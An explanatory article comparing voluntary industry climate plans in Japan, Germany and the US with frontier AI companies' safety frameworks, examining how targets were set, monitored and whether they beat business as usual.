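# What industry voluntary climate plans predict about voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks

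## What are voluntary climate plans and frontier AI safety frameworks?

A voluntary climate plan is a promise by firms, usually made through their trade association, to limit greenhouse gas emissions or energy use beyond what the law requires. Industries in Japan, Germany and several other rich countries made such promises from the mid-1990s, while governments were negotiating the first national emission limits and considering energy taxes. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. In both cases, the firms that have to carry out the commitments also played a large part in writing them. Economists have had more than twenty years to check what the climate plans achieved, whereas the first AI framework appeared only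 in September 2023.

### Three kinds of voluntary approach

Voluntary arrangements vary widely in how much the government is involved. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), a survey for the OECD, sorts them into three types by their level of government involvement.

In a unilateral commitment, firms or their association set and announce their own target and compliance rules. The best-known case is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in Canada in 1984 after a run of serious accidents. In a public voluntary programme, a public agency writes the terms and firms choose whether to accept them. Under the EU's environmental management scheme, for instance, a firm that sets up a management system to the official specification may register and advertise that it has done so. In a negotiated agreement, government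 and industry agree on the target, and the government usually undertakes not to impose a tax or regulation as long as the industry meets it. Börkey and Lévêque report more than 300 such agreements in the EU by the mid-1990s, two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands.

The Declaration of German Industry on Global Warming Prevention dates from 1995 and was revised in 1996 and 2000. In the 1996 version, which was not legally binding, five industry federations promised to cut energy use per unit of output by 20% between 1990 and 2005, and 19 branch associations added their own targets. The signatories accounted for over 70% of industrial energy use. Börkey and Lévêque class the declaration as a negotiated agreement, though an unusual one, because German constitutional law does not let the government sign such a deal. Officials instead took part in the talks, informally recognised the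 result and announced that they would hold back two planned rules, on waste heat and on energy audits.

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, launched its Voluntary Action Plan on the Environment in 1997, just before governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. The economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, writing in Resources (2007), say the plan covered large firms from 58 business associations, which together aimed to hold emissions in 2010 at their 1990 level. They say industry initiated the plan, which makes it a unilateral commitment. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, instead lists it in *Voluntary agreements* (2007) as an agreement between the Japanese government and 34 industrial and energy sectors. Both descriptions have some basis, since Keidanren's members volunteered their targets but did so partly to avoid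 mandatory rules, and by 2007 both they and the government treated the targets as obligations. "Unilateral" is still the better label for how the plan started. Morgenstern and Pizer warn that nearly every voluntary programme involves some conversation with government, so the three types overlap.

### Totals and ratios

An absolute climate target caps total emissions or energy use. An intensity target caps emissions or energy use per unit of output, so the total may still grow if the industry does. The German declaration included both kinds. The potash industry promised a 25% cut in total volume, while the cement industry promised a 20% cut per unit of output.

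A firm can meet a target for emissions per unit of output, known as an intensity target, while its total emissions rise. In 1996 the French aluminium producer Péchiney agreed with its government to cut energy-related carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 19% over the 1990s. The company also expected output to rise by 30%. Together, these figures imply a rise in total emissions of about 5% (0.81 × 1.30 ≈ 1.05), though Börkey and Lévêque give the official projection as 2%. Intensity targets are still defensible, because a firm controls its efficiency much better than it controls demand for its product, and a cap on total emissions rewards firms for closing factories. When the British government let firms choose between the two kinds of target in its 2001 agreements, most chose intensity.

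### Business as usual

Suppose an industry's emissions per tonne of product already fall by 1% a year because companies save money by buying equipment that burns less fuel. Its federation promises to cut emissions per tonne by 10% in ten years. Without the promise, they would fall by 9.6% (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904), so the promise adds 0.4 percentage points. The industry can meet this target and truthfully report a 10% cut while doing almost nothing beyond what it would have done anyway. If output grows by 2% a year over the same period, total emissions end up about 10% higher.

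Business as usual means that no-promise path, which is what the industry would have done without the plan, with prices, technology and other policies unchanged. A baseline is an estimate of that path, and the verdict on a plan depends heavily on that estimate. If the underlying trend in the example were 0.5% a year, business as usual would deliver only a 4.9% cut, and the same promise would be worth about five percentage points. At 1.5% a year, business as usual would deliver a 14% cut, which is more than the industry promised. Two competent economists might easily disagree by half a percentage point about the assumed rate, and that is enough to change whether a plan looks useful or empty.

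The German declaration faced this objection immediately. Börkey and Lévêque cite a 1996 calculation by Jochem and Eichhammer that energy efficiency had improved by 1.8% a year from 1970 to 1993, whereas the declaration implied only 1.2% a year from 1987 to 2005. Over eighteen years, the older rate compounds to a cut of about 28% and the promised rate to about 20%, so by that baseline German industry had promised to improve more slowly than before. The comparison is damaging but not conclusive, because the earlier period includes the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, when expensive energy gave firms a strong reason to save it. The trend from those years may be too demanding a baseline for the 1990s, when energy was cheaper.

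### Why the effect is hard to measure

Once a plan is running, nobody can observe business as usual. The standard alternative is to compare firms that joined with firms that did not, but the IPCC points to two connected problems with this comparison. The first is self-selection, since the firms that join are often those already doing best. The second is that there is no data on what those firms would have done if they had stayed out.

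A hypothetical example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose participants in a plan cut emissions by 8% and non-participants by 3%. If the participants were better-run firms that would have cut 6% on their own, the plan accounts for only 2 points of the 5-point gap, and self-selection accounts for the other 3. The raw figures don't include the 6%, so an evaluator has to estimate it from the firms' earlier records or from non-participants that closely resemble them. The IPCC found that very few studies had dealt with both problems, and added that studies which ignore them can overstate a programme's effect.

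Federation plans are also harder to evaluate because, when most of an industry has joined, few outsiders are left for comparison. The evaluator must rely instead on past trends, other countries or an economic model. An economic slump can complicate the evaluation further, because it lowers emissions and can make a federation with an absolute target look successful for reasons unrelated to its plan. Morgenstern and Pizer note that Japan's economy slowed in the early years of the Keidanren plan.

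### What a frontier AI safety framework contains

"Frontier" AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company names a danger in advance, says what evidence would show that a model poses it, and commits to a response if that evidence appears. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides the contents into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance, which is roughly the order in which a company would use them.

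A frontier AI safety framework begins with a short list of risks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the main companies track three: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and automated AI research, meaning models that can develop their own successors. For each risk, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it says it will require stronger safeguards. Most thresholds are described in words, but a few companies have used numbers, which vary a good deal in what they measure. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of these frameworks, records that the coding company Magic set its threshold at a score of 50% on a public programming test, and that xAI at one stage required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test of whether models lie.

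The next part of a framework covers tests, called evaluations. In some, the model itself attempts dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. Others, called uplift trials, compare people with and without the model's help to measure how much closer it brings them to a goal such as a working laboratory protocol. The company may also state in the framework how often it will test and whether outsiders will take part.

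If a model crosses a threshold, the safeguards apply. One group protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, against theft. Another limits what users can get out of the model by training it to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts. Some frameworks also provide for withholding the model. The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, stated that the company would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, a rule Meta has since loosened. Governance provisions set out who inside the company decides that a threshold has been crossed, who can overrule them, what the company will publish and how it may amend the document.

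### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper for the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November, says that ministers had encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. OpenAI released a trial version of its framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024.

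Four days later, at a second summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google, Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next full summit, in France. The signatories would set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them. The text sets no thresholds or penalties and names no inspector.

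The deadline worked, at least in getting companies to publish. In Zhu's collection, Naver and Magic published in the summer of 2024, and nothing new appeared until February 2025. Seven companies (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia) then published frameworks or drafts between the 3rd and the 17th of that month, around the opening of the Paris summit on the 10th. With these additions, the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled within the year, to at least twelve, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report*.

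Zhu's most recent count, from September 2026, is still twelve. Ten of the twelve companies are among the original sixteen Seoul signatories, and the other two are Magic and Nvidia. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It shows that four of the other six signatories (Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute) had published nothing by late 2025, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework, along with the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

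### Why compare them

In the three-way classification, an AI safety framework is a unilateral commitment. Governments asked for the documents, but each company chose its own thresholds and responses. Börkey and Lévêque describe the typical industry code of the 1990s as having qualitative targets and little provision for monitoring or sanctions. With only modest changes, that description would fit several AI safety frameworks.

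The incentives are also similar. A steelmaker pays to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, but everybody benefits. Likewise, an AI company that spends a month on extra testing protects the public but falls behind its competitors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that one company's precautions are worth less if others do not take comparable ones, which is close to the free-rider problem that Börkey and Lévêque expected in collective climate agreements. Firms in both fields also made their promises when they faced the prospect of regulation. For German industry this was the rules on waste heat and energy audits, and for Japanese industry a possible carbon tax. For AI companies, some regulation has already arrived, since the EU and California have given frameworks a role in law.

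The business-as-usual question, what a company would have done anyway, also applies to safety frameworks, though there is no unit as convenient as the tonne for measuring the difference. A company with no framework would still test its models to some extent, because customers, insurers and courts care whether the models are dangerous. A framework's effect is whatever the company does beyond that.

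Industry federations wrote the climate plans, whereas individual companies write the AI frameworks. A federation's target is an average over its members, so some can lag if others make up the difference, but the plan covers most of the industry. A framework commits one named company and does not cover its competitors. AI companies may be starting to make commitments jointly. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment with the US government on internal controls and independent audits. Two days earlier, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described a reported plan by those three companies to create a shared standards body. It would be modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage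 firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine its members, a power that Keidanren's plan never included.

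## How were the climate targets set and monitored?

Keidanren's member associations, rather than Keidanren itself, chose the targets in its plan. In the June 1997 outline, Keidanren listed as the plan's first characteristic that each industry had used its own discretion, without being compelled by a regulator. Each association had to pick a quantity to measure, forecast how much its members would produce in 2010, and set a target.

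### Four measures to choose from

A target could cover total carbon dioxide emissions, total energy use, or either of these per unit of output. In the 1997 outline, 18 industries had a target per unit of output and 14 had a target for a total. Targets per unit of output remained more common as the scheme grew. By 2012 the Japanese government counted 114 associations with targets, many of them outside Keidanren's own list of 61 participants. *Overview of the Voluntary Action Plan in Japan and Quantitative Analyses* (Akimoto, Tokushige and colleagues, 2015) reports that about two thirds of these had a target per unit of output but none for a total (42 for energy and 33 for carbon dioxide), while the rest had a target for a total (29 for carbon dioxide and 10 for energy).

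In its first progress report, Keidanren (1998) defended intensity targets by arguing that an industry controls its efficiency better than its sales. But intensity also depends on demand. A furnace burns fuel even when it is half empty, so energy use per unit tends to rise when orders fall. Akimoto and colleagues estimated that four associations that missed their intensity targets, representing brass makers, machine-tool builders, limestone producers and franchise shops, would all have met them if output had not dropped between 2008 and 2012.

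An association also had to decide whether to measure output by physical volume or by monetary value. The choice matters most where prices change quickly. If an electronics industry makes 50% more machines while the price of each one halves, its sales fall by 25%. If its emissions stay constant, emissions per machine fall by a third, but emissions per yen of sales rise by a third. Japan's four electrical and electronics associations had been measuring output by its value at current prices, and in 2005 they decided to switch to a value corrected for price changes. The plan's evaluation committee accepted that such revisions could make targets more realistic, but warned against letting associations revise their targets downwards too readily (Keidanren, 2005). It suggested that Keidanren consider a uniform procedure for revisions.

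Kiko Network, a Kyoto environmental group, criticized this freedom in its *Fact sheet of the Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan*, alleging that associations picked whichever measure made their target easiest. Some with falling production chose a total, while others chose a ratio and assumed that production would grow faster than it recently had. The motive is hard to prove, because an industry in decline also has an honest reason to avoid a ratio, as the furnace example suggests. The production forecasts would be better evidence, but many associations did not explain theirs.

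### Adding the promises together

Keidanren combined the associations' targets into a single goal for industry and energy producers to "endeavor" to bring their 2010 emissions below the 1990 level. Converting a target per unit of output into total emissions requires a forecast of output, so the combined goal was only as reliable as those forecasts.

A hypothetical federation has two members, each of which emitted 10 million tonnes in 1990. One promises to hold its total at 10 million. The other promises to cut emissions per unit by 10% and forecasts that its output will grow by 10%, which gives 9.9 million tonnes (10 × 0.90 × 1.10). The federation adds the two figures to get 19.9 million and announces that emissions will stay below the 1990 level of 20 million. Demand is stronger than forecast, and the second member's output grows by 30%. It cuts emissions per unit by 10%, as promised, but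 emits 11.7 million tonnes. The federation's total is now 21.7 million, 8.5% above 1990, although both members have kept their promises.

Keidanren's first results partly fit this pattern. Emissions in fiscal 1997 were 133 million tonnes of carbon, 3.0% above 1990, and Keidanren gave growing production as one reason. It also reported that almost all industries were making progress on the measures they had chosen themselves.

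The forecasts were slow to improve. Keidanren's secretariat recommended a common set of economic assumptions, taken from a government council, but only two industries used them in the 2003 review. A year later, 14 of 34 did. Of the other 20, eight explained what they had used instead and 12 did not. The evaluation committee also asked Keidanren, for the second year running, to explain how the separate targets related to the overall goal.

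Whether 0% was a demanding goal depends on the comparison. Keidanren estimated that under business as usual, emissions would reach 143 million tonnes of carbon in 2010, about 10% above the 129 million of 1990, so on its reckoning level emissions would be a real saving. Kiko Network instead compared the goal with the government's plan for meeting the Kyoto Protocol, which assumed that industry would cut emissions by 8.6% from 1990. The two figures do not cover exactly the same firms, since Keidanren's goal includes energy producers and leaves out companies that had not joined, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. Keidanren's plan covered roughly four fifths of emissions from industry and energy production, so if participants merely held their emissions level, non-participants would have had to cut theirs by about 40% to reduce the total by 8.6%.

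Much of the expected saving also depended on the power companies. Keidanren estimated that cleaner electricity would cut industry's emissions in 2010 by about 12 million tonnes of carbon, out of the 14 million tonnes between its business-as-usual estimate and its goal. The power companies planned to make electricity cleaner largely by using nuclear plants. Kiko Network noted that they were counting on running those plants at 87–88% of capacity, although the rate since 2002 had been 60–70%.

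The typical industry target appears to have been little more ambitious than the goal already set by law, and possibly less. *Japanese Firms' Practices for Climate Change* (Arimura, Miyamoto and colleagues) explains that Japan's energy conservation act set the factories it covered a goal of cutting energy use per unit of output by 1% a year, which compounds to about 12% over the thirteen years from 1997 to 2010. *Japanese Industries' Voluntary approaches* (Komiyama, 2015) puts the average target of 34 Keidanren industries at 10% below their 1997 level. The comparison is rough because that average mixes energy and carbon dioxide ratios.

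Komiyama, an official at Japan's economy ministry, defended the targets by arguing that Japan already had the world's most energy-efficient economy in 1997, which would make each further gain harder. Kiko Network disputed this for industry. It attributed Japan's good national figures to homes and transport, and said Japanese factories were about as efficient as those in Europe and the United States.

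### The German declaration from 1995 to 2000

In *Joint Statement by Keidanren / BDI* (1995), Keidanren and the BDI, the Federation of German Industries, declared that they preferred voluntary agreements to an energy tax. In its own first promise, made the same year, the BDI said German industry would cut its emissions by "up to 20%" between 1987 and 2005. Read literally, any result from no cut to a 20% cut would have kept that promise, and the economists Böhringer and Frondel dismiss it as symbolic in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*. According to the European Environment Agency's *Germany*, a case study of the declaration, the figure referred to emissions per unit of output, and only one association offered an absolute target.

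The German government criticised the wording severely, and in March 1996 industry replaced it with a definite 20%. The same revision moved the base year from 1987 to 1990, in line with international practice. That made the promise more demanding, because industry had fifteen years instead of eighteen to achieve the cut and could no longer count improvements from before 1990.

By 2000, about halfway through the period, most of the 18 participating associations had already met their individual commitments. Industry then raised the overall target to 28%. Böhringer and Frondel attribute the increase partly to stronger government influence, though they do not say what the government objected to. Industry also agreed to cut emissions of six greenhouse gases by 35% by 2012. According to the Rhine-Westphalia Institute for Economic Research (RWI), both targets were again per unit of output.

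| Version | Promised cut per unit of output by 2005 | Base year | Implied improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | up to 20% | 1987 | 0 to 1.2% |
| 1996 | 20% | 1990 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 28% | 1990 | 2.2% |

Each revision was stricter on paper, and the last one exceeded the 1.8% a year that Jochem and Eichhammer had calculated for 1970 to 1993. But some of the tightening was less than it seems. The cement industry's March 1996 pledge kept 1987 as its base year. The firm 20% was still a promise to make "special efforts" to reach 20%, much like Keidanren's "endeavor". *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection* (Kübler, 1998) found that industry had already met most of its 2005 commitments in 1994 and 1995, before it signed the 1996 version.

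The government's role grew with each revision. Böhringer and Frondel think only the 1995 version might count as a unilateral commitment, because government pressure helped produce the later ones. The November 2000 text is, by its title, an agreement between the Federal Republic and German industry.

### Keidanren's annual review

Keidanren monitored the targets using plan, do, check, act, a routine borrowed from factory quality control. Companies reported their data to their association, which added up the figures and passed only the totals to Keidanren's secretariat (Keidanren, 2021). The secretariat calculated the overall result and published it every year, starting in December 1998. Associations could then adjust their measures or targets before the next round.

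Outside review of this process began in July 2002, five years after the plan started, when an evaluation committee was set up (Hasegawa 2014, *The Japanese Business Community's Initiative to Tackle Climate Change*). The committee's report on the 2004 round suggests that it took the job seriously. Members questioned six industries in person and visited Britain, the Netherlands and Germany to study their schemes. They also pursued basic accounting problems, such as two industries counting the same emissions. The number of industries that had resolved this double counting rose from two to 23 in one year, but four industries were still extrapolating their figures to companies that had not taken part in the survey.

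The committee could only make recommendations. When a few associations gave no reasons for changes in their emissions, it wrote that it was "hopeful" they would give reasons in future. It also proposed that professional organisations check industry's figures against government statistics, which suggests that nobody was doing this systematically in the plan's eighth year.

From 1998, the Japanese government ran its own review alongside Keidanren's. Komiyama reports that in 2015, seven working groups of academics and other researchers examined 41 industries under the economy ministry. A joint meeting of two ministries' advisory councils compiled the results, and a body led by the prime minister monitored climate policy as a whole. Officials also used these reviews to press for tougher targets, and 38 of the 114 associations agreed, according to Komiyama.

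The target increases are the best evidence for Keidanren's view that public promises and yearly review push ambition upwards. Carmakers, gas suppliers and cable makers each raised their targets three times. But the timing weakens this evidence. In October 2013 Keidanren counted 39 increases and explained that industries had raised their targets once they were likely to meet the original ones. The increases alone don't show whether these industries were responding to the review or had set their first targets too low.

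Keidanren's current climate plan works in much the same way. Industries set their own targets, and outsiders evaluate their progress each year. In March 2026, Keidanren reported that 63 industries were taking part (Keidanren 2026). In the latest round, one industry, soft drinks, reviewed its 2030 target.

### What outsiders could see

Keidanren received only industry totals, so the public could follow an industry's progress but not a single factory's. Kiko Network had to estimate the efficiency of individual cement works from government energy data, and found that it varied from site to site. The group saw the lack of factory-level data as a practical weakness as well as a failure of openness, because the government could not use the plan to ask a particular factory to improve. Some company-level figures became public through a separate climate law that requires large emitters to report.

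Kiko Network also complained that Keidanren had not disclosed the basis of its targets. The evaluation committee's report partly contradicts this, since 30 of the 34 industries had given reasons for their targets by the 2004 round, although reasons are easier to provide than data. In September 2014, more than a year after the plan ended, the economy ministry opened a website with plans and performance figures. Komiyama presents the website as a way to help third parties evaluate the results.

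German industry, by contrast, accepted an outside monitor from early on. Buttermann and Hillebrand, two of the economists who did the work, explain that RWI was to check the results against the targets every year. It published its first report in 1997, covering 1995 and 1996. The reports became very detailed. In RWI's 322-page *Monitoringbericht 2010*, a typical industry chapter covers data sources, energy use, production, the pledge and emission cuts, and then analyses what caused the cuts. RWI was not fully independent of the industries it checked. The title page of *Statusbericht 2009 zur Umsetzung der Vereinbarung*, by Augurzky, Gülker and colleagues, presents the study as a joint research project of three federal ministries and the BDI.

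Böhringer and Frondel's main complaint is that the monitors collected figures from after the declaration, and that only cement had a long enough data series from before it. RWI could therefore tell whether an industry was on course for its target, but outsiders could not judge whether the target exceeded business as usual. Böhringer and Frondel also ask how the associations had worked out what to promise if they really had no earlier data.

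### What happened to an association that missed

Thirty of the 114 Japanese associations missed their targets. The most important were the electric power companies, which had aimed to emit 9% less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than in 1997 but emitted 4% more, in a period that included the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.

The 4% already included credits, which are certificates for emission cuts made by others, often in developing countries. Hasegawa notes that some industries bought large numbers of them to meet their targets. Credits cost money, so an association that bought them was taking its promise seriously, even if its own factories had not changed. But buying them was also voluntary, and Komiyama lists the plan's "not always guaranteed" implementation as a weakness.

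Keidanren relied on pressure from other industries and from the public instead. Böhringer and Frondel doubt that this works well for a federation. Customers know whom to blame when a single company breaks a promise, but when an association misses an average target, the damage to reputation is spread over all its members, including those that did their share. A company can also do nothing and still benefit if the other members' efforts prevent a tax.

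### Goals inside the firm

A federation's target changes emissions only if companies act on it. Arimura and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 2,676 companies that were listed on Japanese stock exchanges as of August 2010, and 579 replied. Of the companies that replied, 72.7% had a goal for their own greenhouse gas emissions. Only about 20% of the companies with goals had asked a third party to verify them.

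Among surveyed companies with a goal, 37.1% said it was stricter than their association's, 35.8% said it was not, and 27.1% could not tell. Of those that could not tell, thirty said their association did not share its goals, and another fifteen said the two goals used different periods, scopes or units. A company that cannot make the comparison is probably not using its association's target to guide its decisions. The true share that could not tell may be higher, since companies that care about climate policy were presumably more likely to respond.

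### American programmes

The United States preferred public voluntary programmes, but participants still had wide freedom over their targets. *Climate Change* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, examined two of these programmes. The Environmental Protection Agency ran one of them, Climate Leaders, for individual firms and generally expected each firm to set a goal within two years of joining. By November 2005, 38 of the 74 participants had set one. Many of the other 36 had joined recently, but 13 had been members since 2002 and were overdue.

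Nineteen of the goals limited total emissions and 18 limited emissions as a ratio, such as emissions per dollar of revenue. One firm adopted both kinds. The power company Cinergy promised to cut its total US emissions by 5% in ten years, while the drug maker Pfizer promised to cut its emissions per dollar of revenue by 35% in seven. These percentages are not directly comparable, because revenue grows with both sales and prices. If a company does not correct for inflation, price rises of 2.5% a year reduce its emissions per dollar by about 16% over seven years, even if its output and emissions stay the same.

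The Department of Energy's programme, Climate VISION, was closer to the Japanese and German plans because its members were trade groups. Fourteen of the 15 had a numerical goal, and nine of those goals were for emissions per unit of output. Some groups said they would struggle to meet their goals without tax incentives or lighter regulation. Only five groups had reported any emissions. Officials at both agencies told GAO they would remove members that made too little progress, but neither agency had a written policy on when it would do so.

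By the standards of the time, the Japanese and German plans were fairly strict. The IPCC summarises a 2003 review by Nicole Darnall and JoAnn Carmin of 61 voluntary environmental programmes, most of them American and not limited to climate. Two thirds did not require participants to set environmental targets and show that they had met them, and almost half required no monitoring. Programmes run by industry had stronger administrative requirements than those run by government. *Greener and cleaner?* (Darnall and Carmin, 2005) sorts programmes into four types by rigour and warns that outsiders have little information for telling them apart, so a lax programme can pass for a rigorous one.

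## Did the federation plans cut emissions below business as usual?

The federations met most of their targets, but it is much less certain that they emitted less than they would have without the plans. For Japan, the estimated cut ranges from almost nothing to about a sixth, depending on the baseline. For Germany, only one industry had enough data for economists to attempt an estimate.

### What the federations reported

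In Japan, 84 of the 114 associations with targets met them. Komiyama explains that the economy ministry scored each association by dividing the cut it made by the cut it promised, so an industry that promised 10% and delivered 17% would score 170%. Of the 84 associations that met their targets, 52 scored between 100% and 150%, and the other 32 scored higher. Akimoto and colleagues show that 18 associations delivered less than half of what they had promised, and 15 of these had intensity targets.

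This score shows whether an association kept its promise, but a small promise inflates it. Keidanren reported in 2022 that Japan's internet providers scored 2,393% under its next plan, which ran from 2013 to 2020. A cut can't exceed 100%, so the providers must have promised a cut of about 4% at most.

Emissions from the 34 industrial and energy industries in Keidanren's plan averaged 12.1% below the 1990 level in fiscal years 2008 to 2012. The goal had been only to stay below that level. These industries emitted about 507 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, so the cut was about 61 million tonnes a year. In 2014 the Japanese government called the plan "sufficiently successful".

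Hasegawa, who presented the results for Keidanren, divided the 12.1% fall into three parts. Growth in production added 2.0 percentage points, and lower emissions per unit of output took off 14.0. Changes in the carbon content of fuel and electricity contributed 0.0 points, although Keidanren had originally expected cleaner electricity to provide most of the saving. The plan still beat its goal because production grew very little and emissions per unit of output fell. That 14% fall works out at about 0.75% a year from 1990 to 2010, while Japan's energy conservation act already set factories a goal of cutting energy use per unit by 1% a year.

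A comparison with 1990 is also a poor measure of the plan's effect. Böhringer and Frondel call this kind of baseline "status-quo-conserving", because it assumes that nothing would have changed without the plan. Keidanren's own business-as-usual forecast, of emissions about 10% above 1990, is no better a baseline, because it was presumably based on much more growth than the 2% that Japanese industry achieved. The slower growth may account for part of the apparent saving of about a fifth against that forecast.

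### A trend line for German cement

Böhringer and Frondel could compare a pledge with the earlier trend for only one German industry, cement. In March 1996 the industry promised to cut its fuel use per kilogram of cement by 20% between 1987 and 2005, which they translate into a target of 2,800 kilojoules per kilogram.

They took the yearly figures from 1974 to 1995 and fitted a straight line through them:

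fuel use = 43,636.11 − 20.37606 × year

Fuel use was therefore falling by about 20 kilojoules per kilogram each year, or 0.63%. For 2005, the line gives 43,636 − 40,854 = 2,782 kilojoules, slightly below the promised 2,800. The industry had apparently promised about what its existing trend would already deliver. Böhringer and Frondel also fitted a curve with a constant percentage decline and report that it performed equally well, but they round its coefficients too heavily for readers to reproduce its forecast.

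They then drew a 99% forecast interval around the line. If the old trend continued, a single year's figure should fall inside this interval 99 times out of 100. The target was well inside it, so they could not reject the hypothesis that the industry was following business as usual.

But this test could have missed a substantial effect. The reported standard error for the slope, 3.19, implies that energy use in individual years typically differed from the trend line by about 95 kilojoules per kilogram. For a forecast ten years beyond the data, the 99% interval widens to roughly 330 kilojoules on either side. German cement makers would have had to use less than about 2,450 kilojoules per kilogram in 2005, 12% below the trend, to fall outside that interval, so the test would probably have missed a plan that saved 10%.

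If the target of 2,800 kilojoules is 20% below the 1987 level, the industry used 3,500 in 1987, but the fitted line gives only 3,149 for that year. The gap of 351 is almost four times the line's typical error, so either 1987 was a very unusual year or the pledge and the historical series measure fuel use differently. Böhringer and Frondel do not discuss the discrepancy. If the measures differ, comparing the trend's 2,782 with the target's 2,800 is a mistake. A 20% cut from the fitted 1987 figure would bring fuel use to 2,519 kilojoules, about 9% below the trend, and the pledge would look fairly ambitious.

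Some other choices in the analysis favoured the industry. The baseline excludes the years before 1974 because fuel use dropped by about a fifth that year, at the time of the first oil shock. Starting in 1960 would have raised the average improvement from 0.63% to 1.3% a year. At that rate, fuel use would have fallen from its 1995 level to about 2,620 kilojoules by 2005, so the pledge would have been weaker than business as usual.

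They also left out energy prices because they were writing in 2002 and could not know future prices. They point out that fuel prices were moderate and fell between 1995 and 1999. Cheaper fuel gives firms less reason to save it, so without a pledge the industry might have improved more slowly than its old trend. In that case, staying on the trend would have taken some effort.

Böhringer and Frondel base their doubts about the other German industries on a theoretical argument that a firm has little reason to pay for a public good such as a stable climate unless doing so saves it money or it fears a tax.

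### Growth, a changing economy and cleaner production

Japan had more data. Lu, Sugino and colleagues (2021), in *Success and Failure of the Voluntary Action Plan*, divided changes in Japanese emissions into three effects, using 197 sectors that together cover the whole economy. They start from an identity:

total emissions = Y × the sum over all sectors of (s × c)

Here Y is the country's total output, s is a sector's share of that output, and c is the sector's emissions per unit of output. Growth in the whole economy increases emissions by raising Y (the scale effect). A shift from steel towards services reduces emissions by changing each sector's s (the composition effect). A steelworks that emits less per unit reduces emissions by lowering c (the technique effect). A climate plan is supposed to work mainly through the technique effect.

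To measure each effect for a sector, Lu and colleagues multiply the logarithm of the relevant change by a weight L:

effect = L × ln(new value ÷ old value)

L = (new emissions − old emissions) ÷ (ln new emissions − ln old emissions)

L is a kind of average of the sector's old and new emissions. Using it makes the three effects add up exactly to the total change.

Suppose a cement industry's emissions fall from 100 to 90 while national output grows by 20%, cement's share of that output falls by 25%, and emissions per unit of output stay the same (1.20 × 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.90). L is then 94.9. The scale effect is +17.3, the composition effect is −27.3 and the technique effect is zero, for a total of −10. Emissions fell because the industry's output shrank by 10%, not because its production became cleaner.

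Lu and colleagues found something similar for Japanese manufacturing as a whole. Between 1990 and 2011, the composition effect cut manufacturing emissions by more than 250 million tonnes, while the technique effect raised them by about 50 million. Among the 26 sectors they matched to Keidanren's plan, the composition effect lowered emissions in about 70%, while the technique effect did so in only about 40%. The results varied considerably among the largest sectors.

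| Sector, 1990 to 2011 | Composition effect (million tonnes of CO₂) | Technique effect (million tonnes of CO₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Pig iron (steelmaking) | −76.8 | −37.0 |
| Cement | −29.6 | +12.7 |
| Petroleum products | −21.8 | −3.3 |
| Chemicals | −10.8 | +10.7 |
| Paper | −7.6 | +4.0 |

At face value, these figures contradict Keidanren's account, in which lower emissions per unit of output more than explained the fall. One likely reason is that the two analyses measured output differently. For each industry, Keidanren used the measure of production most closely related to energy use. Lu and colleagues used Japan's input-output tables, which record the value of what each sector sells, and mention no correction for price changes.

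Prices can greatly change the result. Suppose that cement in the example above also becomes 20% cheaper. Its share of national output in yen then falls by 40%, and its emissions per yen rise by 25%. The composition effect becomes −48.5 and the technique effect +21.2, even though the kilns haven't changed. The real cement figures show this pattern. Akimoto and colleagues found that Japan's cement makers used the same amount of energy per unit of output in the target period as in 1997, which suggests that falling prices may explain part of the apparent deterioration.

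Lu and colleagues also swap two labels in their paper. They define one symbol as emissions per unit of output and another as a sector's share of output, but a few lines later they call the first "composition" and the second "technique". The same swap in the results would reverse the conclusion, but the error seems to be confined to the text. If the results were swapped too, cement makers would have cut their emissions by 30 million tonnes through cleaner production, which is hard to reconcile with their flat energy use. The positive composition effect for services also makes sense only with the normal labels, because services were a growing part of Japan's economy.

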